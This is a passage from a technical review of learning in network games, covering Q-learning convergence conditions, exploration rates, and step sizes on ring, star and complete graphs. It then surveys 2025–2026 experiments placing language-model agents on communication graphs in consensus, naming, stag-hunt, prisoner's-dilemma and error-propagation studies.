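In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied learning in typical games, with payoffs drawn at random, rather than in a single counterexample of the kind that can prove an impossibility theorem. Their players score each action by what it would have earned, forget old scores at a rate α, and favour high-scoring actions with strength β. The ratio α/β measures exploration. When it is large, players choose almost at random and their strategies soon settle.

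For unrelated payoffs and many actions per player, they calculated that p players settle on a unique rest point only if the ratio, suitably scaled, exceeds √(e(p − 1)). This limit is 1.6 for two players, 3.7 for six and 16.4 for 100. Below it, players with opposed interests mostly behave chaotically, and the chance that a player picks a given action can vary by a factor of 10²⁰ over time. Players with aligned interests settle on one of several rest points, depending on where they start.

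Sanders and colleagues could check the formula only with two to five players, because a game with ten players and ten actions each has 10¹¹ payoffs. In their random games, every player affects every other, so the interaction graph is always complete.

### Q-learning and where it comes to rest

Most results for sparser graphs concern Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Each player i keeps a score Q for every action a and updates it after each round:

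Q_i,a(t+1) = (1 − α) Q_i,a(t) + α r_i,a(t).

Here r_i,a is the expected reward of the action given what the neighbours are doing, and α is the learning rate. The player then chooses each action with probability

x_i,a = exp(Q_i,a / T) / Σ_b exp(Q_i,b / T).

The exploration rate T determines how often the player tries actions with lower scores. Suppose each neighbour of a firm on the ring chooses standard B half the time, so that A earns the firm 1 and B earns it 1.2. Once the scores match these rewards, the firm chooses B 55 per cent of the time if T is 1, and 88 per cent if T is 0.1.

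When the learning rate is small, a differential equation approximates the process:

dx_i,a/dt = x_i,a × [ r_i,a − r̄_i + T Σ_b x_i,b ln(x_i,b / x_i,a) ],

where r̄_i is the player's average reward. The first part makes an action more likely if it earns more than average. The second pushes all actions towards equal probability. The two balance when r_i,a − T ln x_i,a is the same for every action, which means that x_i,a is proportional to exp(r_i,a / T). Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium. It approaches a Nash equilibrium as T falls to zero.

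On the ring of three where each player wants to differ from the next, choosing each action with probability 1/2 is a rest point for any T. Small disturbances fade if T is above 1/4 and grow if it is below. Q-learning is an uncoupled rule, but it can find the Nash equilibrium of this game when T is above 1/4. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Q-learning misses the equilibrium in similar games. When one of player 3's payoffs is 1.5, for example, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, but Q-learning with T = 0.3 rests at about 0.59, 0.45 and 0.53.

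### How much exploration is enough

Write A_ij for the table of what player i earns against player j. In a polymatrix game, player i's payoff is then

u_i = Σ_j g_ij x_iᵀ A_ij x_j.

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, describe the links by their intensity of identical interests,

δ = the largest value of ‖A_ij + A_jiᵀ‖ over all links,

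where the norm ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. If one side of a link always wins what the other loses, the two tables cancel and δ is 0. It is large when both sides gain together.

If every link carries the same pair of tables, and ρ is the spectral radius of the graph, Q-learning has a unique rest point and reaches it from any start whenever every player's exploration rate satisfies

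T > ½ δ ρ.

The proof uses the same idea as the uniqueness results for games on known networks, strong monotonicity:

1. Give each player a bonus for randomising, −T Σ_a x_i,a ln x_i,a. The rest points of Q-learning are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game with this bonus.
2. Compare two sets of strategies that differ by d_i for player i. The bonus resists the difference with a strength of at least T |d_i|² for each player.
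3. Each link can reinforce the difference by at most δ |d_i| |d_j|. Summed over all links, this is at most ½ δ ρ times the sum of the |d_i|².
4. If T exceeds ½ δ ρ, the resistance always wins. The game with the bonus is then strongly monotone, which guarantees a single equilibrium, and Q-learning converges to it.

Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, state the condition without the factor of one half, as T > δρ. That version is safe but twice as strict. With δ = 1, the two conditions give:

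| Graph | Spectral radius | T above ½δρ | T above δρ | Spectral radius with 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Star | 2.24 | 1.12 | 2.24 | 9.95 |
| Complete | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 99 |

On the ring, the required exploration doesn't depend on the number of players. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier condition that used the largest number of neighbours any player has instead of the spectral radius. For a star of 100 players, it required ten times as much exploration, because it applied the hub's number of neighbours to every player.

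In simulations, Hussain and colleagues looked for the smallest exploration rate at which learning settled. As they added players, this rate stayed flat on the ring. On the complete graph it rose in proportion to the number of players, and on the star it rose more slowly.

### What the condition costs the six firms

The standards game is a hard case for the condition. Adding the two payoff tables of a link gives the matrix with rows (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.4), so δ is about 2.28. The game has a potential, so Q-learning in continuous time settles at any exploration rate T, but when T is low it may settle near either all-A or all-B. The table compares the guarantee with the exploration rate at which the all-A rest point disappears.

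| Graph | Guaranteed unique above | Actually unique above | Share of choices that are B at the guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2.28 | 0.38 | 53% |
| Star | 2.55 | 0.39 | hub 56%, leaves 52% |
| Complete | 5.71 | 0.94 | 53% |

The guarantee requires about six times as much exploration as the firms need. Part of the excess comes from payoffs that affect nobody's choice but do change δ. An example is a fixed sum that a firm receives whenever its neighbour uses A, whatever the firm itself does. Subtracting such sums cuts δ from 2.28 to 1.21 without changing how the firms learn.

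The cost of so much exploration is that the firms hardly coordinate at all. On the ring at T = 2.28, each earns 1.08, compared with 1.4 if all used B and 2 if all used A. A firm could gain 0.13 by always choosing B. Hussain and colleagues show that the most a player can gain in this way at a rest point is exactly

T × (max_a ln x_i,a − Σ_a x_i,a ln x_i,a).

They use this formula in a scheme for lowering exploration. A central program starts from exploration rates high enough to guarantee convergence, repeatedly lowers the rate of whichever player has the most to gain, and stops when learning no longer settles. They tried it on 500 random games with 15 players on a ring, and the players' possible gains usually fell.

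The scheme would lead the six firms to B, the worse but risk-dominant standard, just as rare mistakes led players to the risk-dominant choice in the models of the 1990s. As T falls from 2.28, the only rest point moves smoothly from 53 per cent B towards all-B. A rest point near all-A appears only when T drops below 0.38, by which point the firms already choose B 97 per cent of the time.

Players also don't all have to explore equally. Under another condition from Hussain and colleagues, each player's exploration rate must exceed their number of neighbours times the most that one neighbour can change the reward of an action. That maximum change is 1 in the standards game, so the star's hub needs a rate above 5, but its leaves only need a rate above 1.

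### Random networks with up to 200 learners

An engineer who sets the radio range of a swarm of robots chooses roughly how many neighbours each has, but not the exact network. Leonte and colleagues therefore studied random networks in which each pair of N players has a link with probability p. With probability at least 1 − ε,

ρ ≤ (N − 1)p + √(2(N − 1)p(1 − p)L) + ⅔L, where L = ln(2N/ε).

The first term is the average number of neighbours. Exploration above δ times this bound guarantees convergence. (Their theorem omits δ, but the lemma behind it requires δ.) With 200 players, p = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 29, although the network's spectral radius is typically about 11. With a million players and an average of ten neighbours each, the bound is only 40. The exploration rate that guarantees convergence therefore depends mainly on the average number of neighbours and only weakly on the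 number of players.

A similar bound covers networks with communities. It replaces the average number of neighbours with the average in the best-connected community.

Leonte and colleagues tested the theory by running Q-learning for 4,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.1, and counted a run as settled if strategies barely moved in the last 300 rounds. One of their games is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie gives one side of the link 0.5 and takes 0.3 from the other, so δ is 0.2. On sparse networks with p = 0.05, all 50 runs settled at an exploration rate below 2.0, even with more than 150 players. With p = 0.75, learning could fail with as few as 25 players. The same pattern appeared in a game where every link had different payoffs, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

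Another test used 200 players divided into five communities with different densities of internal links. Over 1,024 runs, strategies in the sparser communities fluctuated less at the end. Players in these communities may therefore need less exploration than the theorem's threshold, which is the same for every player.

These games are a favourable test in one respect, because more exploration stabilises learning without moving it away from equilibrium. In both the rock-paper-scissors variant and the network version of an example by Lloyd Shapley, choosing each action a third of the time is a Nash equilibrium and also a rest point of Q-learning at every exploration rate. In the standards game, more exploration stabilises learning but also moves it away from equilibrium.

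### Zero-sum links and the size of a step

If every link is zero-sum, δ is 0 and any positive exploration is enough for Q-learning to converge, however dense the network. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves that Q-learning with positive exploration approaches its unique rest point exponentially fast in a broader class of games, where payoffs add up to zero over the whole network after rescaling. A linear program can find the Nash equilibria of these games.

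The result holds for the differential equation, in which players adjust continuously. Real learners adjust in steps, and the graph then matters again. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors on a network, near the point where everybody mixes equally, disturbances fade only if

T > ρ √(α / (3(2 − α))).

| Graph | T needed, learning rate 0.1 | T needed, learning rate 0.01 | T needed, continuous adjustment |
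|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.26 | 0.08 | any positive rate |
| Star | 0.30 | 0.09 | any positive rate |
| Complete | 0.66 | 0.20 | any positive rate |

In this game, the players' strategies cycle as each player responds to the others. With large learning steps, players overshoot and the cycles widen unless there is enough exploration to prevent it. More neighbours make the strategies cycle faster, so keeping the cycles from widening takes smaller steps or more exploration.

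For the variant that Leonte and colleagues simulated, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1.6 for 200 players with p = 0.05, and about 2.7 for 25 players with p = 0.75. This agrees with their finding that the small dense network was harder to stabilise than the large sparse one. The condition ½δρ would put the limit for the 200 players at only about 1.1, which is enough to guarantee convergence in continuous time but not at a learning rate of 0.1.

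Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved that when learners update in discrete steps, a large and diverse population can behave chaotically even if its interests are strongly aligned, leaving everyone worse off. Their learners use multiplicative weights, which is closely related to Q-learning.

Xue and Bailey (2026), in *From Scalar Games to Unconstrained Network Zero-Sum Games*, found a general way to work out step sizes at which learning converges on zero-sum networks. They start with the simplest zero-sum game, in which one player picks a number u to raise a·u·v and the other picks v to lower it. If a learning rule converges on this game for every step size up to a limit, and that limit doesn't rise as a grows, then the rule also converges on any network of zero-sum links when its step size is within the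 limit for a = ‖M‖. Here M is the matrix that contains the payoff tables of all the links.

This works because every gain in a zero-sum network is somebody's loss, so M equals the negative of its transpose. A change of coordinates then splits the network into separate simple two-player games, the strongest of which has strength ‖M‖. If the rule works on that game, it works on the whole network.

If both players follow their current slope, they spiral outwards in the simple game at any step size, so this rule also fails on every network. An optimistic rule, which uses twice the current slope minus the previous one, converges in the simple game for step sizes below about 0.58/a. With rock-paper-scissors on every link, ‖M‖ is √3 × ρ and the step-size limit is 1/(3ρ), which is 0.17 on the ring, 0.15 on the star and 0.07 on the complete graph.

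The theorem covers only players who can choose any number, positive or negative. Xue and Bailey leave open the case where players choose probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. They also assume that all players use the same learning rule, although players' step sizes may differ by fixed factors.

### Sharing what one has learned

All these learners work alone. They could also share what they have learned over a communication graph, which can be dense without adding links to the interaction graph. Benjamin and Abate studied this for mean-field games, in which the population is so large that each player responds only to the overall distribution of behaviour. Each learner improves a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and estimates how well it does. Learners then send their policies and estimates to their neighbours and tend to adopt the policies with the best estimates.

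Benjamin and Abate proved that learners who share over a network need less experience than independent learners but more than a population that copies one central learner. In their experiments, sharing was considerably faster than learning alone and often came close to central learning.

A simple calculation shows how the graph affects the gain. Suppose six learners each find a policy whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and everybody always adopts the best policy they hear of. The average quality is then:

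| Communication graph | No sharing | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Star | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Complete | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A single round on the ring brings most of the gain. Real learners gain less because their estimates are noisy and a policy that was only lucky can spread. A policy's quality may also change as others adopt it, just as a quick route to work becomes slow once everybody takes it.

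## Language-model agents on communication graphs: experiments of 2025 and 2026

A Q-learner follows a fixed formula, so researchers can calculate how much exploration it needs. Since 2025 they have also placed language models on graphs as players. Each model receives a text prompt that describes the game and what has happened so far, and it replies in text with an action, a message or both. Its possible moves therefore include any text it could write, as Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

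Experimenters set the communication graph by choosing whose messages appear in whose prompt. They can also describe the graph in the prompt, and the model may then reason about players whose messages it can't see. The experimenters don't specify an update rule, so they have to infer one from what the models do, and it may change with the wording of the prompt.

### Do models average what they hear?

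DeGroot's averaging rule predicts that a group's opinions converge to an influence-weighted average of the starting opinions, at a speed determined by the second-largest eigenvalue λ₂. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions with 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds, mostly on random networks. Each agent began for, against or neutral on the topic, and in every round it read its neighbours' latest statements and wrote a new one. Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored the statements.

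The agents agreed about as fast as predicted. Disagreement halved in roughly

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds. With the weights used earlier for averaging, that would be 2.4 rounds on the six-player ring and 0.8 on the complete graph. But the final opinions did not follow the starting ones. Averaging correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against in only 32 per cent of cases, which is no better than guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay there. On veganism the drift went the other way.

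A small bias can produce both results. Suppose each agent averages as usual and then moves 2 per cent of the way towards an opinion that the model is biased towards. After 80 rounds the group has covered 80 per cent of the distance to that opinion, whatever the graph. On the ring of six, disagreement shrinks to 0.735 of its size in each round instead of 0.75, a difference that would be hard to notice. The bias has the same effect as adding a player who never changes her opinion and to whom every agent gives a weight of 2 per cent in each round.

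Shared errors weaken the argument that large crowds are wise, which assumes independent errors. If each agent's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 8 points and an individual part with a standard deviation of 6, a thousand agents on any graph still have a typical error of about 8 points.

Yazici and colleagues told each agent in its prompt how much weight to give its own view. The match in speed may therefore partly reflect Gemini's ability to follow instructions. When the prompts left out these weights, the final spread of opinions was twice as large.

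*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, October 2026) measures the weights that language models give their neighbours instead of prescribing them. It tests how eight small open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families respond to a single message. Each model apparently stated its confidence in a claim first, then read another agent's confidence and stated its own again. The weight is the share of the gap between the two confidences that the model closed. If a model at 20 per cent hears 80 and moves to 50, it gives its neighbour a weight of one half. If it moves to 10 instead, the weight is −1/6, which no averaging rule allows. Across 73,080 trials, including controls without a message, between 5 and 24 per cent of weights were negative, depending on the model. Some of this may be drift, because the models also change their stated confidence when they receive no message.

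Dhayalkar let groups of 12 agents talk for eight rounds on a ring, a star, a complete graph and a small-world network. On false claims, groups of Llama-3.1-8B ended with an average confidence of 14 per cent and groups of Gemma-3-4B with 79 per cent. Changing the graph moved final confidence by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

The paper's title overstates this result. When everybody has equal influence, averaging predicts the same end point on every connected graph, and connectivity affects only the speed. The drift and the weak effect of stubborn agents do contradict the theory. Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents, using the measured responses in place of the models, and fixed up to a tenth of them at 95 per cent confidence. If the others gave half their weight to a random neighbour, averaging would move them from 50 to about 85 per cent in 30 rounds.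 In the simulations, the stubborn agents shifted the population's average by at most 15 points.

### Agreeing on a letter

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, June 2026) studies a naming game, in which no answer is right or wrong and agents only need to agree. In each round, one randomly chosen pair of linked agents plays. Each agent picks one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice, and gains 100 points if the letters match or loses 50 if they don't. A run lasts up to 1,600 rounds, or about 200 games per agent. All agents are copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their prompts list their last two, five or ten games. They must answer with a single letter and no written reasoning.

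Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used eight networks of 16 agents, each agent with three neighbours, and ran every combination of network and memory length 18 times, for a total of 432 runs. They call four of the networks decentralised because these have short paths and little clustering. The other four, which they call centralised, have more clustering or longer paths, but no hubs, since every agent has three neighbours.

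| Games remembered | Rounds to settle, decentralised | Rounds to settle, centralised | Final matches, decentralised | Final matches, centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 615 | 190 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

A run counts as settled once the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, which may be more than one. By this measure, longer memory slows settling on decentralised networks and speeds it up on centralised ones. Longer memory also left more letters in use on both kinds of network, and centralised networks kept more letters in use than decentralised ones at every memory length. The 190 rounds are therefore the time a divided population takes to stop changing.

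Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' choices with two simple learning rules. Under fictitious play, an agent chooses the letter that its recent partners have used most. Under reinforcement learning, it chooses the letter that has given it the best payoffs. Fictitious play fitted the agents' choices better at every memory length, which makes them similar to the players in Young's 1993 model, who best-respond to a sample of past play.

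Fictitious play also suggests why the effect of memory reverses. Suppose two of an agent's three neighbours always use P and the third always uses Q. If the agent picks the letter it remembers seeing most often and tosses a coin to break ties, it chooses Q 33 per cent of the time with a memory of two games and 14 per cent with a memory of ten. On a clustered network, short memory keeps the borders between local conventions moving, so one convention takes a long time to win. With long memory, the borders freeze early and several conventions survive. On a network with little clustering, there are few places where borders can settle, so long memory mainly delays agreement on a common letter. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert similarly argue that long memory preserves outdated information on decentralised networks and reinforces consistent local experience on centralised ones.

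Morris's theory of contagion predicts the fragmentation. No letter is better than another, so a group can keep its own letter if every member has two of its three neighbours inside the group. In earlier simulations of players who start with different choices, clustering also delayed settling. The runs with a memory of two fit this result, but in those with a memory of ten the clustered networks settled three times as fast.

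In all eight networks, agents who connected different parts of the network matched their partners less often than the other agents did, and longer memory made this worse. In the theory of communities with leaders, mismatches also occur at the borders between communities.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave two other models 240 of the decisions Gemini had faced. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95 per cent of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94 per cent. Whole runs could still diverge, because small differences in single decisions can add up over many rounds.

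### Telling agents about the graph

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, also from June 2026, kept the visible messages fixed and varied what the agents knew about the limits. Four agents play a stag hunt. An agent who hunts stag earns 10 if all four do so and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 3. Stag is therefore worth choosing only if the agent thinks there is at least a 30 per cent chance that the other three will all choose it too. Before each choice, every agent announces one non-binding word. Each agent's payoff depends on all the others' choices, so the interaction graph is complete, and only the communication graph changes.

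The study comprises 720 trials of five rounds each and six model families. The main group consisted of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, and other groups included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often all four agents in the main group hunted stag, with 20 trials per cell:

| Whose words an agent sees | Prompt describes the limits | Prompt doesn't mention them |
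|---|---|---|
| Everybody's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| The hub's; the hub sees everybody's (star) | 0% | 80% |

Chwe's theory of protest, which assumes that people know whom they cannot hear from, predicts the collapse in coordination, because on a ring of four no player hears from all three others. When the models knew about these limits on communication, Llama and Qwen still chose stag on the ring 67 and 59 per cent of the time, but DeepSeek and Mixtral did so only 8 and 7 per cent of the time, and the group fails if even one player refuses.

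The agents who didn't know about the limits cooperated even though they saw no more than those who did, which Chwe's theory doesn't allow for. Their prompts also left out the number of players, so an agent that saw two announcements of "stag" may have believed it had seen everyone's. This belief is false, but nothing contradicts it as long as all four hunt stag and earn 10. Battigalli and colleagues would call this a self-confirming equilibrium. In their example a false belief keeps people silent, but here it helps the group.

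El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who know about the communication limits start to worry about the intentions of players they can't hear. The shorter prompt leaves out both the limits and the number of players, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Even when every agent saw every announcement, cooperation was 30 points higher with the shorter prompt. A prompt that gave the number of players but didn't mention the limits would help. The result for the ring held across the choice of models, with cooperation between 96 and 100 per cent in every group when the agents didn't know about the limits.

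When one of the four agents always announced "stag" and then hunted hare, the group could never succeed, yet the other three still chose stag half the time.

### Prisoner's dilemmas with and without news of the neighbours

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Two older results about players who imitate successful neighbours serve as benchmarks. Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that evolution favours cooperation when its benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the average number of neighbours. Santos and Pacheco found that scale-free networks, which have a few hubs with very many links, promote cooperation.

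In November 2025 Qiu (2025) released *NetworkGames*, in which 50 copies of LLaMA-3.2-3B play for 20 rounds. Each agent's prompt gives it one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, and the agent chooses separately against each neighbour. The prompt also reports what share of its neighbours cooperated in the last round. Qiu ran the game with and without that report:

| Network | Clustering | Cooperation rate with the report | Cooperation rate without it |
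|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, four neighbours each | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Small world, 10% of links rewired | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Small world, 50% of links rewired | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Scale-free | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Qiu's explanation for the first three rows is that tight clusters protect cooperators on the regular network, while shortcuts let defection in. But the regular network has the least clustering and the most cooperation, which contradicts this. It also has shorter paths than the small world with few rewired links, so it was probably a random network in which every agent has four links. The three networks ranked in the same order by cooperation with each of three random seeds, but cooperation on the regular network ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 between seeds, more than the gap between networks. With Gemma-3 and Qwen-2.5, cooperation differed by about 0.01 between networks,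 except that it was higher on the scale-free network with Gemma-3.

The last column shows that, without the report, cooperation is about the same on every network. In imitation theory, a player treats all its neighbours alike and copies those who do well, so a cooperator can benefit from having other cooperators nearby. Qiu's agents can cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another, so without the report each pair plays its own game. The graph matters only as a communication graph, through the report's one sentence about what the neighbours did.

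Hubs had a larger effect. On a scale-free network, the cooperation rate was 0.68 when the five best-connected agents had a warm, sociable personality, 0.28 when they had a commanding, goal-driven one, and 0.44 when personalities were random. This fits the influence of hubs in theories of averaging and conventions. However, hubs also take part in many of the games, so some of the change is their own play.

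*Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, *IEEE Access*, 2026) describes agents that follow a fixed rule, which gives 40 per cent weight to imitating neighbours, 35 per cent to the agent's own payoff and 25 per cent to advice from Llama-3.3-70B. Forty agents played for 50 steps, and de Curtò and de Zarzà made six of them defectors at step 30. Shortly before this, about 68 per cent of the agents cooperated on each of the three networks. Over the last ten steps, 60 per cent cooperated on the small-world network, 55 per cent on the random one and 46 per cent on the scale-free one.

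Cooperating in this game costs a player 1 or 2 points and gives the partner 3 or 4, so the ratio of benefit to cost is at most 4. The rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues says that evolution favours cooperation only if this ratio exceeds the average number of neighbours, which was about five or six here. Yet about half the agents cooperated, probably because they did more than imitate each other. Good payoffs also made them more cooperative, and Llama consistently advised cooperation early on. The scale-free network had the least cooperation, although Santos and Pacheco's result suggests it should have the most. But each network had only one run, and cooperation typically varied by eight percentage points from step to step, so the ranking is uncertain.

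In another version, agents followed Llama's advice directly. Most ended up either always cooperating or always defecting, and they hardly reacted when six agents became defectors. Over ten runs on small-world networks, their final cooperation rate was 60 per cent, compared with 61 per cent under the full rule.

### How mistakes spread in a team

Many practical systems use several models to answer one question. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, presented in November 2025, Shen, Liu and colleagues studied teams of six GPT-3.5 agents on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The agents answered in a fixed order, and each read the answers of the earlier agents it was linked to. The networks ranged from a chain to one in which every agent read all earlier answers.

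Shen and colleagues made one agent give a wrong answer to 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, and recorded how often the team's answer became wrong. They also gave one agent the right answer to 500 questions that the team had got wrong. For errors, their index of influence was up to 19 per cent lower on the chain than on the full network. For correct answers, it was 10.5 per cent higher on the full network than on the chain. The index gives less weight to agents with many links, so the difference in how often answers changed may well be larger. Teams with a moderate number of links were the most accurate.

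Theories of herding predict this trade-off. Removing links from a team leaves some agents less exposed to one another's errors, like the people who see nobody in the random networks of Acemoglu and colleagues. Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, and built a program that chooses a network for each question. Two earlier programs that remove links automatically did no better than random networks of moderate density.

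### Small groups, short runs and replaced models

Most of these groups are too small to show the differences between graphs that theory predicts. With six players, averaging takes about three times as long on a ring as on a complete graph, but with 100 players, hundreds of times as long. The largest networks on which models played had 300 agents, in Qiu's study. Dhayalkar's 10,000 agents were simulated based on measured responses.

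Some of the runs are also too short. If agents on a ring of 12 averaged opinions, each giving half the weight to its own, 57 per cent of the slowest-fading disagreement would remain after the eight rounds Dhayalkar ran. Five rounds of a stag hunt are too few to show whether agents who know about the limits would eventually learn to trust the players they don't hear. None of the experiments tests the theorems about how long a population takes to leave a bad convention, because those theorems concern rare errors over long periods.

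Small changes in wording can matter more than the graph. Pairs of LLaMA-3.2-3B agents cooperated 7 per cent of the time when their prompts gave neither their own personality nor their opponent's, compared with 49 per cent with personalities. In Dhayalkar's simulations, populations based on Qwen2.5-3B ended with an average confidence of 30 per cent when messages sounded assertive and 61 per cent when they sounded hesitant, with the same graphs and starting opinions. El Mir and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt, so their 20 trials per condition may be less independent than 20 groups of people would be.

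Newer and stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small Llama models, and they may hunt stag more or less often. A model that reasons further ahead might give more weight to the risk that players whose messages it doesn't receive won't hunt stag, or it might infer that those players face the same uncertainty and that all would gain by hunting stag. The graphs and games are easy to reuse, so researchers could find out by repeating the stag hunt with current models and stating the number of players in every prompt.
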